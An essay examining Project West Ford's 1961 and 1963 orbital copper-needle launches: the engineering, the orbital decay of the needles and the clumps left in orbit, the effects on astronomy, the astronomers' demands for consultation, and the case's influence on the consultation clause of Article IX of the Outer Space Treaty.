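# Project West Ford's orbital needles as a precedent for unilateral risky experiments

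## What was put into orbit, and how long it stayed

Project West Ford was a Cold War experiment in long-distance radio. In 1961 and again in 1963, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre in Massachusetts working for the US Air Force, launched packages of hair-thin copper needles to form a ring around the Earth and reflect radio signals across the United States. Each needle was a dipole, a wire about half as long as the radio waves it was meant to scatter. The first package failed. The second produced a sparse belt of dipoles that carried messages between Massachusetts and California and then fell out of orbit over about three years. It also left clumps of needles that never separated, some of which are still in orbit.

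Astronomers in many countries objected to Project West Ford, and it flew without the agreement they had demanded. The case has since served as a precedent for the view that anyone planning an experiment with hard-to-reverse effects on other people should consult them first. That view now bears on the release of the most capable general-purpose AI models. How strongly the case supports it depends first on what was put into orbit and how long it stayed there.

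### A substitute for the ionosphere

American commanders in the 1950s had few ways to reach forces overseas. *Thirty Years of Research and Development in Space Communications at Lincoln Laboratory* (Ward and Floyd, 1989) lists several teletype cables, a few dozen voice channels, and high-frequency (HF) radio as the links across the Atlantic in the middle of that decade. HF signals travel long distances by bouncing between the ground and the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. Solar storms disturb that layer, and an enemy can jam the signals. In August 1958, a US thermonuclear test high above the Pacific, near Johnston Island, exposed another weakness when it destroyed the ionosphere over a vast area. The loss of HF radio halted commercial flights across the ocean.

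Walter Morrow of Lincoln Laboratory and Harold Meyer of the company Ramo-Wooldridge took up the problem that year at an Army summer study. They suggested that if the natural reflector vanished, two orbiting belts of wires could replace it, one over the poles and one over the equator, a few thousand kilometres up. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Looking Back*, a retrospective by its former assistant director Donald MacLellan, calls the result "an artificial ionosphere". A cloud of wires had clear military appeal because it has no electronics to fail and no single part worth shooting at.

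The radio frequency determined the length of the needles. Lincoln Laboratory worked at about 8 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 3.75 centimetres. The needles measured 1.78 centimetres, about 5 per cent less than half the wavelength (1.87 centimetres), because a real wire resonates at slightly under half a wavelength. Shorter needles would have been easier to pack and spread, but they need shorter wavelengths, and Ward and Floyd explain that at some point adequate ground stations become too difficult to build.

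The payload's weight follows from the same dimensions. A needle 17.8 micrometres thick and 1.78 centimetres long has a volume of about 4.4 × 10⁻¹² cubic metres. Copper has a density of 8,960 kilograms per cubic metre, so one needle weighs 40 micrograms. The planned belt, some 63,000 kilometres around, was to contain 480 million needles weighing 19 kilograms in total, which is the figure Ward and Floyd give.

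### The launches of 1961 and 1963

Separating the needles was harder than getting them into orbit. *The West Ford payload* (Waldron, MacLellan and Crocker, 1964) describes the method. Engineers set the needles in a binder of naphthalene, the traditional ingredient of mothballs, which turns directly from solid to vapour. They formed the mass into a cylinder and spun it about its axis. In the vacuum of space, sunlight would evaporate the binder, and needles would leave the surface of the spinning cylinder as it shrank.

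The first package left Vandenberg Air Force Base in California on 21 October 1961, together with another payload. Two weeks later, the Harvard Crimson reported that the needles were "lost in space" and that scientists did not know whether the container had ejected them. Later accounts disagree about what happened. According to MacLellan's retrospective, the ejection mechanism failed to spin up and "no dipoles were released". A 2013 review in NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* instead attributes the failure to the design and unforeseen thermal effects, because of which the dipoles "did not dispense individually". It links seven small catalogued objects to the launch, all still in orbit in 2013. It also cites radar data from the mid-1990s that point to a population of small debris above 2,500 kilometres, possibly more clumps from 1961.

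*Project West Ford Payload Telemetry System* (Higgins, Jacobson and Rankin, 1964) may bear on the dispute. It describes an early, round instrument canister, fixed to all of its needle packages, that never left its carrier and sent no data. If that canister flew in October 1961, the account gives MacLellan's version some support, but the paper does not name the launch. Either way, the seven tracked objects are hard to explain if the package stayed whole.

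The second launch followed in May 1963 with a redesigned dispenser. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Debris Cloud Catalog* dates the release to 10 May, in a nearly circular orbit between 3,606 and 3,683 kilometres up that passed close to both poles. This time a canister attached to two of the needle disks sent back data for a little over five days. The disks started out cold, at 3 °C, and the sensors registered no change in their size for two days. The spin, which should have been 400 revolutions a minute, measured between 0 and 90. Higgins and colleagues suspected that the package had begun to spin about the wrong axis, and a later test canister, launched without any dipoles, confirmed this.

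Spin affects how well the needles come off, so the wobble may partly explain why a large share of them never separated. Shapiro, Jones and Perkins (1964), in *Orbital properties of the West Ford dipole belt*, estimated from light measurements that about half were orbiting singly. NASA's review, citing a post-mission investigation, puts that share at 25 to 45 per cent, or roughly 120 to 215 million needles.

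### What the belt carried

The needles that did separate spread along the orbit and formed a full ring in about 40 days, as Shapiro and colleagues had predicted. Two stations used the ring, one at Camp Parks in California and one in Massachusetts. Each had a dish 60 feet (18 metres) across and a transmitter of 20 to 40 kilowatts.

Communication worked best before the needles had formed a ring. *The West Ford belt as a communications medium* (Lebow, Drouilhet and colleagues, 1964) reports data rates of 20,000 bits per second at the start and around 100 by the end of the first 50 days. Digitised voice was transmitted in the first week, but after the 50 days the only traffic was teletype.

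The decline happened because the needles spread out. Only needles in the small region where the two stations' beams crossed could relay a signal to the other coast. Each beam was 0.15 degrees wide, or about 10 kilometres across at a distance of 4,000 kilometres, so the crossing region was roughly 1,000 cubic kilometres. Ward and Floyd put the density of the closed belt at five needles per cubic kilometre. On those figures, only a few thousand of the well over a hundred million needles were relaying the signal at any moment. In the first days, the crossing region had held more of them because they were still bunched together.

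By then, active satellites such as AT&T's Telstar 1, launched in 1962, were a better alternative. They received a signal, amplified it and sent it back. Ward and Floyd call West Ford "an undeniable success" but say it had little operational impact, because passive reflectors required every user to have a large, complex terminal and provided limited capacity. Lincoln Laboratory itself moved on to active satellites.

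### How sunlight brought the needles down

At 3,600 kilometres there is almost no air to slow a compact object, so it can stay in orbit for centuries or much longer. Lincoln Laboratory expected controversy and designed the belt so that sunlight would remove it.

Sunlight exerts a pressure of about 4.5 millionths of a newton per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The acceleration this gives an object depends on the ratio of the area facing the Sun to the object's mass. A needle of thickness d, length L and density ρ, lying side-on to the Sun, has an area of d × L and a mass of ρ × (π/4) × d² × L. The length cancels, so the ratio is 4/(πρd), or 8 square metres per kilogram for copper 17.8 micrometres thick. (A needle tumbling at random presents about a fifth less area on average.) The resulting acceleration is about 36 millionths of a metre per second squared, a hundred-thousandth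 of the Earth's pull at the needles' altitude.

Such a small push matters because it repeats the same way on every orbit. Sunlight speeds a needle up during the half of each orbit when it moves away from the Sun, and slows it down during the half when it moves towards the Sun. Extra speed at one point of an orbit raises the opposite side, while lost speed lowers it. The energy gained and lost cancels out, so the average height hardly changes, but the circular orbit stretches into an ellipse as one side sinks and the other rises.

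Whether the pushes from sunlight keep adding up for years depends on the orbit. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly rotates the long axis of an elliptical orbit. For a polar orbit at 3,650 kilometres, the axis turns by about one degree a day, and the Sun's direction as seen from the Earth also shifts by about one degree a day. Because of this match, or resonance, sunlight kept stretching the orbit month after month. At a badly chosen altitude, the stretching would have stopped after a while and then reversed.

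Shapiro and colleagues found that 250 days after release the low point of the orbit had dropped by more than 800 kilometres, within one kilometre of the theoretical prediction, though they called so exact a match fortuitous. At that rate, about 3.2 kilometres a day, a low point that began at 3,600 kilometres needs a little under three years to reach the upper atmosphere. Drag there lowers the high point of each successive orbit, and the needle soon comes down. The 1964 forecast was that most single needles would last less than three years and none more than five. According to MacLellan's retrospective, the belt was gone by late 1965, while Ward and Floyd say it was gone by early 1966. Shapiro and colleagues expected the needles to survive re-entry and float to the ground intact, with a minuscule chance that anyone would ever find one.

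### Why the clumps stayed

None of this works for a compact object, because it has too little area for its mass. If a hundred needles stick together side by side, the bundle is ten times as thick as one needle, and its ratio of area to mass falls tenfold, to 0.8 square metres per kilogram. A million needles pressed into a solid ball would weigh 40 grams, measure two centimetres across, and have a ratio of about 0.008, a thousandth of a single needle's.

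Real clumps are looser than a solid ball. NASA's review describes them as still strongly affected by sunlight, and its plot of one clump that re-entered in 2007 shows the high and low points of its orbit swinging widely over the decades. But a weaker push stretches the orbit more slowly, so the long axis can drift out of step with the Sun before the low point reaches the atmosphere. Sunlight then makes the orbit rounder again, and the cycle repeats. In *Effects of the West Ford belt on astronomical observations*, MacLellan, Morrow and Shapiro (1964) expected most clumps to fall within ten years but wrote that some "will orbit indefinitely".

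One clump, listed in *WESTFORD NEEDLES*, was passing within 301 kilometres of the Earth on 10 October 2022 and came down 18 days later, after 59 years in orbit. Another, tracked by Orbital Radar, orbits at altitudes between 2,162 and 4,952 kilometres. Sunlight has stretched its orbit too, but its lowest point is still far above any air that could slow it.

The US tracking network has catalogued 144 small objects from the 1963 package since 1966, and according to NASA 46 of them were still in orbit in 2013. Jeremia (2026, *MIT built a ring of copper wire around Earth in 1963*) checked two public catalogues on 8 October 2026 and found between 36 and 39 West Ford clumps listed as in orbit. The true number is a little uncertain because only 23 objects had a recent orbit on record and the same status in both catalogues. The last recorded re-entry was in April 2024. These counts include only pieces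 large enough for radar to track, so they provide little information about the smaller clumps that the 1964 forecast also covered.

### What the belt did to astronomy

*West Ford Dipole Belt* (Sandage and Kowal, 1963) reports that a large telescope at Palomar Observatory in California detected the belt at least four times in the second week of May 1963, within days of the release. At its brightest, the belt added about 4 per cent to the natural glow of the night sky in blue light. Sandage and Kowal looked again in the third week of June, just as the ring was closing, and could not find it. The belt had become too faint for their equipment to pick out against the sky. It may still have added some light, but too little to matter in practice to most observers in 1963.

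The International Astronomical Union (IAU), the world body of professional astronomers, made the broader assessment through its own West Ford committee. The committee's statement of November 1963, printed in the *Report of the Executive Committee 1961-1963*, compared the observations with forecasts that several groups of astronomers and engineers had published in 1961 and 1962. The scattered sunlight was never brighter than forecast. The radio echo near 8 gigahertz also fitted the forecasts, once the committee allowed for fewer than half the needles working. At lower frequencies, the belt unexpectedly scattered more than separate needles should, which the committee attributed to needles that had come off in clusters or chains. It concluded that "with the observing techniques in use today" the experiment had not harmed optical or radio astronomy.

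The Space Science Board, which reviewed West Ford for the US National Academy of Sciences, published the same verdict in March 1964, but this does not count as a second, independent finding. The passages quoted in Physics Today's *Project West Ford* (1964) match the IAU statement word for word, and the radio astronomer John Findlay chaired the Board's committee while serving as secretary of the IAU's. A third body, a consultative group under COSPAR (the Committee on Space Research of the International Council of Scientific Unions), had not yet reported when the IAU's Executive Committee wrote its report on the period. MacLellan, Morrow and Shapiro also concluded that neither needles nor clumps had ever interfered with an observation, and that collisions with spacecraft were improbable, but all three worked on the project and Morrow had proposed it.

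Still, the finding of no harm looks sound. It rests on measurements by both Lincoln Laboratory and outside observatories, and it agrees with forecasts made before the launch. But the committee was judging only how one test belt, with more than half its scatterers missing, affected the telescopes of 1963, and it warned that better instruments might be more vulnerable. An operational system would have needed far more copper, and regular replacement as the needles fell. The Space Science Board had worried about such a system as early as 1960, and the 1963 measurements did not settle that concern, although the committee thought the same methods of calculation could be trusted for similar belts.

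### Three senses of "reversible"

Lincoln Laboratory could say with some justice that its experiment was temporary. Whether it was reversible depends on what the word means.

Some effects are reversible because someone can undo them on command. Satellites with fuel come fairly close to this. In early 2013, the controllers of Landsat 5, an American Earth-observation satellite, fired its engines several times, which cut its remaining time in orbit from several decades to under 25 years. No one could do this for West Ford's needles, which had no engines or receivers and were individually too small to track. If the June observations had shown serious damage to astronomy, Lincoln Laboratory could only have waited for the needles to come down.

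An effect can also fade by itself, as the separated needles did, on a schedule that theory had predicted well. No one could control the belt for the roughly three years it lasted. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens in the meantime, since an observation spoiled in 1964 would still be lost after the needles were gone in 1966.

The West Ford needles would leave orbit quickly only if the hardware worked. The payload had to reach a suitable orbit, and a block of naphthalene had to evaporate evenly from a cylinder that kept its spin. In 1961 the dispenser failed, and in 1963, by most estimates, it dispersed fewer than half the needles. This limited the effect on astronomy, because clumped copper presents far less surface to sunlight and radio waves than the same copper spread out as needles, so the belt was fainter than planned. But it also left material in orbit for longer, because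 the clumps that failed to disperse were what stayed up.

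## What the astronomers asked for, and what they were granted

Before launching the needles, Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force could notify astronomers, consult them or seek their consent. Notifying people means telling them about a plan before carrying it out. Consulting them means asking for their views and considering them, but keeping the power to decide. Seeking their consent means going ahead only if they agree. Much of the quarrel over West Ford came from blurring these terms. American officials said they had consulted foreign scientists extensively, while astronomers still complained that nobody had properly consulted them.

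### Advice in secret

Consultation began privately in September 1959, when Walter Morrow and two colleagues took the plan to Lloyd Berkner, chairman of the Space Science Board. The Board appointed a group under Oswald Villard, an electrical engineer at Stanford, with three astronomers among its members. *Setting Fire to the Last Forest* (Barentine, 2025) reports that 33 outside scientists had taken part by April 1960. The astronomers among them accepted that a single test belt would do no serious harm, so long as nobody asked them to call it necessary or desirable. They were more worried that a successful test might tempt both the United States and the Soviet Union to launch denser belts. In its confidential report of 15 April, the group recommended that the Air Force end the project.

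Seven weeks later the group reversed its position. Barentine, drawing on the historian Lisa Ruth Rand, attributes the change to Berkner, the chairman the group was advising, who pressed individual members to drop their opposition. Berkner expected the military to launch regardless of what astronomers said, and thought they would have more influence over the test if they cooperated.

Their advice still had some effect. In June 1960 the Board judged the first test harmless but said it was "very much concerned" about an operational system. It recommended that the government declassify the scientific side of the project, announce it through international scientific bodies, and set up a committee of radio astronomers to work with the developers. Morrow gave the first international notice that September, 13 months before the first launch, when he described the scheme to the International Union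 of Radio Science in London. The union's radio astronomers responded with a resolution of "grave concern". The project had been called Needles until a State Department official, concerned about appearances, asked for something "less ominous" and suggested Sugar Candy and Cobweb.

### Who had to prove what

The Board's new committee, under the radio astronomer John Findlay, first met in August 1960. In *West Ford and the scientists*, Findlay (1964) said it tried to inform scientists throughout the world about the project and its effects, which amounted to giving notice. The committee also examined Lincoln Laboratory's forecasts and questioned the laboratory's staff. This was closer to consultation, but all the committee's members worked at American institutions.

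Leo Goldberg, a Harvard astronomer who chaired the Board's Astronomy Committee, thought the Board's scrutiny inadequate. Delbert Terrill's history of space law (Air University, 1999) summarises the letters Goldberg wrote to Berkner in November 1960 and January 1961. Goldberg did not fault the Board for letting the project continue, but he wanted it to evaluate the plan more carefully. He also raised the question of who bore the burden of proof. If astronomers had to show why the project should not go ahead, they needed the data behind it, which the government had not released.

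Berkner answered that "unsubstantiated expressions of fear" about this experiment or its "successors" were not enough, and that he wanted evidence from the astronomers. But he also passed their concerns on to other Board members, and the Board kept recommending that the technical details be made public.

Some of the data appeared in four papers in the Astronomical Journal in April 1961. The Board arranged for 1,400 reprints and sent 1,100 of them to individual members of the IAU, 800 of whom lived outside the United States. This notice was generous but only partly met Goldberg's complaint. William Liller, a member of Findlay's committee, wrote the paper on optical astronomy. He warned that his results depended on Lincoln Laboratory's figures for the density of the needles and how fast they would spread. Nobody could check those figures because the details of the orbit and the dispenser were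 still classified.

Astronomers most clearly influenced the choice of orbit. The Air Force had planned to launch by the end of May 1961, but it changed its requirements for the rocket, which could then no longer reach the altitude where sunlight would bring the needles down quickly. The Air Force proposed another altitude, where the needles might have stayed up for more than 20 years. Findlay's committee urged it to wait for a suitable rocket, and it did. Barentine reports that the committee reasoned that no one could predict how sensitive telescopes would be two decades later, or how dark the sky would look from an observatory in space.

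### The White House policy and the Berkeley resolutions

Foreign astronomers had no comparable channel. In August 1961 the Council of Britain's Royal Astronomical Society wrote to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, calling it "inconceivable" that anyone could contemplate such a step without the fullest consultation. The Council mistakenly attributed the project to NASA, so the publicity had evidently not made clear who was running it.

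Within days the White House had a policy, which Wiesner sent to Berkner on 11 August. The Defense Science Board's *West Ford Communication Techniques* (1965), a report by a panel of Pentagon advisers, reprints it in full. The government would plan no further launches of dipoles until it had evaluated the first experiment, and it would carefully consider the findings of foreign as well as American scientists. Any later belt would depend on that evaluation and on safeguards against harmful interference with science. The government would also give astronomers everywhere timely information and invite them to observe the test.

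In its policy, the government promised consultation on every belt except the one it was about to launch. For that belt, it said it expected no harmful effects and offered astronomers the chance to measure any that occurred.

The IAU met in Berkeley, California, later that month. Findlay recalled that some members were evidently hearing of West Ford for the first time, despite the reprints. On 24 August the assembly adopted two resolutions without a dissenting vote, making a different request in each.

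In the first resolution, printed in the International Astronomical Union's *Resolutions Adopted*, the astronomers maintained that "no group has the right to change the Earth's environment" significantly without a thorough international study and an agreement beforehand. They were demanding consent, although they did not specify whose. Their practical request was narrower. They asked governments to consult the IAU before any space experiment that could affect astronomy, and not to launch until it was "established beyond doubt that no damage will be done to astronomical research".

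In its second resolution, on West Ford itself, the IAU thanked the United States for announcing its plans well ahead of the launch and welcomed the new policy. But it was "completely opposed to the experiment" until published papers had clearly settled how long the belt would last and others had had adequate time to study them. If the needles proved short-lived and harmless and the experiment went ahead, the IAU wanted the fullest possible observations. It also asked the US government to give full access to the project to a group of astronomers acceptable to both sides.

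This opposition was conditional, and Lincoln Laboratory had a realistic chance of meeting the condition. The IAU also pressed it less hard than the general principle in the first resolution. In its covering letter of September 1961, which the Defense Science Board also reprints, the IAU asked recipients to do their utmost to make governments comply with the first resolution, but sent the second "solely for your information".

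### Fifty-eight days

The first package went up on 21 October 1961, 58 days after the vote. By then Lincoln Laboratory had published a calculation of the kind the IAU wanted. Irwin Shapiro and Harrison Jones's "Lifetimes of orbiting dipoles" appeared in *Science* that month and, as Barentine reports, predicted that the needles would re-enter in about seven years. Shapiro and Jones had published the general method with a colleague in *Science* in 1960.

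So Lincoln Laboratory could say that it had put the lifetime question to scientists, but it could hardly say that it had given them enough time to study it. Astronomers had at most three weeks between the paper and the launch. In that time they could read the paper, and a specialist could perhaps repeat part of the calculation, but they could not publish a considered reply.

Even a published calculation could not have settled the matter entirely. Władysław Turski of the Polish Academy of Sciences pointed out in 1962 that a minor error in the orbit could change the belt's lifetime enormously, and that a partial failure might have unpredictable effects. The clumps still in orbit support the second point. Doubts about the lifetime had also been in the news at the end of 1961, when Science News carried an item titled *West Ford Needles Could Orbit 100 Years*.

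The IAU's opposition depended on how long the needles would stay in orbit, but the government had meanwhile been advised that, for this one belt, the lifetime did not matter much. In September a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, led by the statistician John Tukey, concluded that the experiment could proceed "without danger to science" even if the needles stayed up for very many years.

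Astronomers had ample notice of the 1961 launch. American astronomers were also consulted, with some effect. The IAU withheld its consent, and its condition was at best half met when the launch went ahead.

### From opposition to no objection

The failure of the first package gave astronomers time that the launch schedule had not allowed. In March 1962 the Board's committee circulated a full account of what had gone wrong. That spring it advised that any new belt should orbit at an altitude that would keep it short-lived, and that information should reach the world's astronomers quickly. In his Air University history, Terrill links this advice to astronomers gaining seats on the Board's study group after the failed launch. The change was probably one of degree, since Findlay's committee had included astronomers from the start.

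British scientists used the time to work out the effects themselves. In papers of 1962, which Barentine summarises, the radio astronomers Bernard Lovell and Martin Ryle found that even the planned test belt could limit observations with large radio telescopes, because it would scatter signals from transmitters on the ground. For small radio telescopes with the receivers of the day, they expected severe interference only when the telescope's beam and a transmitter's beam met at the same point on the belt, which they thought very unlikely in the near future. Donald Blackwell and Robert Wilson calculated how much sunlight the belt would scatter. They put its brightness at 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ units and the darkest natural sky's at 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, so the belt would add about 2 per cent to the sky's brightness.

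These were the substantiated concerns that Berkner had demanded. Those about a single belt were fairly mild, except for the ones about large radio telescopes. In May 1962 the IAU's West Ford committee dropped its opposition to another test and chose to cooperate in observing it. The IAU's Executive Committee later decided not to object either.

The shift brought the project closer to consent than it had ever been, but the United States had already refused to make its plans depend on anyone's agreement. In a March 1962 position paper for the UN's outer space committee, the American delegation rejected the idea that "consultation with and approval by other countries are prerequisites" for its space activities, arguing that such a commitment would unacceptably limit American freedom of action. It added that no other government had ever expressed official concern to the United States. The objections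 had come from scientists and their unions, and no international body had the authority to approve or forbid an experiment in orbit. In 1961, the American radio astronomer Frank Drake had called for an international forum to decide "whether the experiment should be done at all".

According to the Air University history, COSPAR deplored West Ford, demanded prior consultation and in May 1962 set up a consultative group on potentially harmful space experiments. The group was weaker than Drake's forum. It could evaluate proposals and make recommendations, but it could not stop a launch. In 1964, COSPAR found that the belt had not interfered with astronomy. It then asked that scientists, and the IAU in particular, check in advance that any similar proposal was harmless.

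### The second launch and Stevenson's assurances

Whether the 1963 launch complied with the White House policy depends on whether the failed package counted as the first experiment. If it did, the government had evaluated a malfunction and learned nothing about how a belt affects astronomy. Otherwise, the second package was the single test that the policy had allowed. A smaller launch is harder to reconcile with the policy's wording. On 9 April 1962, a month after repeating at the UN that it planned no additional launches of dipoles until it had analysed the first, the United States put six large dipoles into orbit to test whether electric charge would drag dipoles down. The effect proved insignificant, which helped to answer the astronomers' own question about how long dipoles would stay in orbit.

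Astronomers had known of the general plan for more than two years when the second package flew, but they had little warning of the date. The Board told the IAU's committee and volunteer observers on 3 May 1963 that a test would take place "in the near future". The public announcement followed three days later, and the rocket launched on 9 May. *Information Furnished in Conformity with General Assembly Resolution 1721 B (XVI)* (UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, 1963) lists an American letter to the Secretary-General that mentions West Ford, but the letter is dated 29 July, after the launch, so it gave no advance notice.

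Once the belt was up, cooperation was good. Lincoln Laboratory aimed its transmitter at the needles so that Findlay could search for the scattered signal with an 85-foot (26-metre) radio telescope. He detected nothing in two attempts, although the signal should have been strong enough. The cause may have been trouble making the two beams overlap.

The Soviet Union condemned West Ford at the United Nations, and the US ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, responded with four assurances. The United States would carry out no more such experiments until it had fully analysed this one, and none without scientific safeguards. It would also share the results with interested scientists of all nations, consult scientists before any further activity of this kind, and give advance notice of launches.

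The value of these assurances depends on when Stevenson gave them, and the sources disagree. Terrill's Air University history quotes them without a date but places them before the launch of May 1963. Barentine, citing the New York Times of 16 June 1963, puts Stevenson's defence of the project in June. June seems more likely, because a promise to analyse the results of "this one" fits an experiment already under way. If so, Stevenson was promising prior consultation about future belts a month after the only successful one had been launched.

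### Two standards of proof

Neither side's proposed standard works as stated. Nobody can establish beyond doubt that a belt will not harm instruments that do not yet exist, so the IAU's first resolution, read literally, could block almost any experiment in orbit. Edward Purcell, a Harvard physicist on the presidential panel, objected in New Scientist in 1962 that if no weighing of risks can ever justify an irreversible step, "responsible action is simply blocked, while irresponsible action remains unchecked". A strict standard that binds only those who announce their plans also gives others a reason to stay silent. An editorial in Science in September 1961 had argued that astronomers would almost certainly never have noticed the belt if the United States had kept the test secret.

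The International Astronomical Union (IAU) had a serious reason for asking so much, however. Astronomers build more sensitive instruments every decade, and the IAU warned that signals "barely, or not, detectable today" would probably interfere seriously with later research. Evidence that a belt does not harm existing telescopes does not rule out that later interference.

Limiting the needles' lifetime makes their effect on astronomy easier to predict. If the needles will be gone in a few years, the experimenter only has to consider the telescopes likely to be working in those years, which astronomers can forecast fairly well. If the needles may stay up for decades, no forecast is good enough, as Findlay's committee had recognised when it asked the Air Force to wait for a better rocket. The IAU's second resolution was therefore a much more workable standard than its first, because it demanded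 published proof of a short life and time to study that proof.

Berkner's rule has a different defect, which is that it favours any project whose sponsor keeps the data secret, because critics then cannot substantiate their fears. The British papers suggest that the rule becomes reasonable once the data are public. Even then, it is hard to apply to a project's "successors", because nobody has yet chosen their size or orbit. Sandage and Kowal, who had measured the 1963 belt from Palomar, could at least scale up their result. They wrote that a belt with 100 times the payload would at first be four times as bright as the natural night sky.

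Lincoln Laboratory studied a larger belt with 800 kilograms of dipoles, about 40 times the copper launched in 1963, in an orbit of indefinite lifetime. By 1965 a Defense Science Board panel that included Goldberg found it hard to imagine that such a belt would not endanger more than one branch of science, and held that the government would have to prove otherwise. No one had to apply this rule, because the panel advised against an operational belt on grounds of military cost and effectiveness alone. Although Goldberg had complained to Berkner, the panel also credited the experimenters with having "cooperated fully with the scientific community" in assessing the test.

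### In what sense the launches were unilateral

An act is unilateral when one party alone decides on it but it also affects others. By that definition both launches were unilateral, despite all the advice the government took. The first was more clearly so, because the United States launched after the IAU had stated its opposition. Before the second, the IAU had decided not to object, and organised astronomy had arguably come to tolerate the test. But an objection would not have been binding, since the American delegation had told the UN that the United States needed no one's approval. Some astronomers still saw this freedom to act alone as the real harm. Lovell said two weeks after the launch that the damage lay partly in "the attitude of mind which makes it possible without international agreement and safeguards".

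## The lesson drawn from the case

Lovell's complaint about an "attitude of mind" applied whether or not the needles had spoiled anyone's observations. Sandage and Kowal found the test belt harmless to telescopes on the ground, but made a similar point in the same paper. Barentine quotes their warning that "once the principle of unilateral contamination is accepted, the doors are opened" to disaster.

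The lesson that people have since drawn from West Ford can be set out as an argument:

- The act affects people who had no part in the decision.
- It is hard to reverse.
- Those people may know of harms that the actor has missed.
- So the actor should consult them before going ahead.

Outsiders have a claim to be heard because the experiment affects them. They must be heard before launch, since a later complaint cannot bring the needles down. Even a selfish actor has a reason to listen, because outsiders can have knowledge the actor lacks. These reasons support consulting outsiders, but they don't establish a duty to obtain their consent. That duty needs a further premise, such as the IAU's claim that no group has the right to change the Earth's environment significantly without agreement, and it also requires deciding whose agreement counts.

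### Who has used the case, and for what

Space lawyers mostly use West Ford to explain where a rule came from. In *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities*, Listner treats it as the unintended origin of a duty to consult that military space programmes have since avoided.

Astronomers cite Project West Ford in their dispute over satellite constellations, large groups of similar satellites that together provide a service such as internet access. SpaceX launched the first 60 satellites of its Starlink constellation on 23 May 2019. Later that year, Scientific American's *A Fight for the Purity of the Night Sky* compared the two cases and reached a conclusion close to the argument above, that astronomers and industry can get along if they talk "at the right time and in good faith".

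The *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021), by a working group of the Canadian Astronomical Society, is harsher. It lists West Ford among many "unsustainable practices" and describes the astronomers' concerns as "largely dismissed". That phrase is too strong, since American astronomers persuaded the Air Force to wait for a better orbit. For constellations, the report goes beyond consultation and recommends that companies obtain the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples before launching satellites that affect the night sky over Canada.

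*Space Sustainability* (2026), a book chapter from the Swiss university EPFL, instead uses the case as evidence that people in the 1960s foresaw the crowding of orbits. It attributes the delay in acting to incentives, since an operator who limits debris pays the full cost while everyone shares the benefit.

Writers on deliberate changes to a planet make only a weak connection between West Ford and unilateral experiments. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, considers whether alien civilisations could veil whole galaxies in clouds of tiny dipole antennas. He fears that similar clouds around a planet could cause an environmental catastrophe within a few centuries, and mentions West Ford as a real but nearly harmless forerunner. He worries more about the technology than about who should decide to use it.

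Two scientists who had helped review the project drew a more favourable lesson. Purcell wrote in 1962 that West Ford's most significant result might be the precedent of bringing such a question into the open for quantitative study. Findlay called the decision to fly under stated policy conditions "responsible and rational". Both were partly judging their own work, but the case is indeed also a precedent for reviewing a military experiment in public before carrying it out.

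### What Article IX requires

The Outer Space Treaty, the basic agreement on what states may do in space, came into force in October 1967. Article IX requires a state to "undertake appropriate international consultations before proceeding" if it has "reason to believe" that something it or its nationals plan "would cause potentially harmful interference with activities of other States Parties" in the peaceful exploration and use of space. Another state that expects such interference "may request consultation".

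Listner argues that the word "potentially" sets the threshold so low that almost any space activity could cross it, and calls this a "hair trigger". But the state planning the activity is the first to judge whether it has reason to believe the activity would cross that threshold, and political interests are likely to influence its judgement.

The clause protects the activities of states that have joined the treaty. Astronomers benefit only through their governments, and only if observing space from the ground counts as exploring or using it. The space-policy scholars Michael Byers and Aaron Boley, whom Barentine quotes, take West Ford as strong confirmation that it counts.

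Article IX does not require consent or define harmful interference. During the negotiations, Japan proposed that states report to the UN Secretary-General, but the Soviet Union objected that direct contact would be faster, and the final text leaves the method of consultation open. Scientific American therefore overstates the rule by saying it requires international scientific study before potentially harmful experiments. The IAU had asked for such a study in 1961, but states did not promise one.

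Article IX might have changed nothing in October 1961. The Space Science Board had told the IAU that the test would not interfere with astronomy, so the United States could have denied having any reason to believe it would. It is also unclear who would have requested consultation, since the objections had come from scientists, not governments.

### Where the clause came from

Listner credits West Ford with the consultation clause, based on Terrill's history of space law. Terrill relied on a paper that Major Norman Thorpe, an Air Force lawyer, gave in November 1967, five weeks after the treaty came into force. Thorpe was close to the events, but the three accounts amount to one piece of evidence.

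In December 1963, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for space, and its sixth principle has nearly the same wording on consultation as Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. The rule therefore reached the treaty through the declaration, and whatever prompted the rule had happened by the end of 1963. West Ford fits this timing, since the second launch took place that May and the Soviet Union attacked the project at the UN.

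Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test in space in July 1962, damaged at least eight satellites. It did far more demonstrable harm than the needles, and states negotiating over harmful experiments could hardly have ignored it. However, they answered the nuclear danger mainly with bans. *Protection of the Outer Space Environment* (1987), a law article, attributes the consultation provision to West Ford and says that prohibitions on nuclear tests and on nuclear weapons in orbit resolved the nuclear concern. The demand for consultation also predates Starfish Prime, since COSPAR had set up its group on potentially harmful experiments two months earlier. Barentine says the explosion made the Air Force keener to launch the second package of needles. The test may still have won support for a rule that covered any "activity or experiment".

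Fear of contaminating other planets better explains a separate sentence of Article IX. It requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" when exploring space, and to avoid harming the Earth's environment by bringing back extraterrestrial matter. Listner links this sentence to West Ford too, through COSPAR. But the sixth principle of 1963 contains nothing similar, and states have applied the sentence through rules for keeping spacecraft and samples clean.

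West Ford is thus the most likely main source of the consultation clause, though probably not the only one. The complaint came from astronomers, but governments wrote the clause. *The exclusive making of space law* (van Eijk, 2025) points out that a committee of 28 states drafted both the declaration and the treaty by consensus. By the end of 1963 the United States had accepted the duty to consult that it had rejected in March 1962, but it still had not accepted a duty to obtain approval.

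### How the rule has fared

Listner, writing in late 2022, found that no state had ever formally invoked the duty to consult or the right to request consultation. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test in January 2007, Japan asked for an explanation only afterwards. Western intelligence agencies probably knew a test was coming, yet no government requested consultation. Listner attributes this to both superpowers wanting to keep military activities secret. A state that used Article IX against a rival would strengthen a norm that the rival could later use to pry into that state's programmes.

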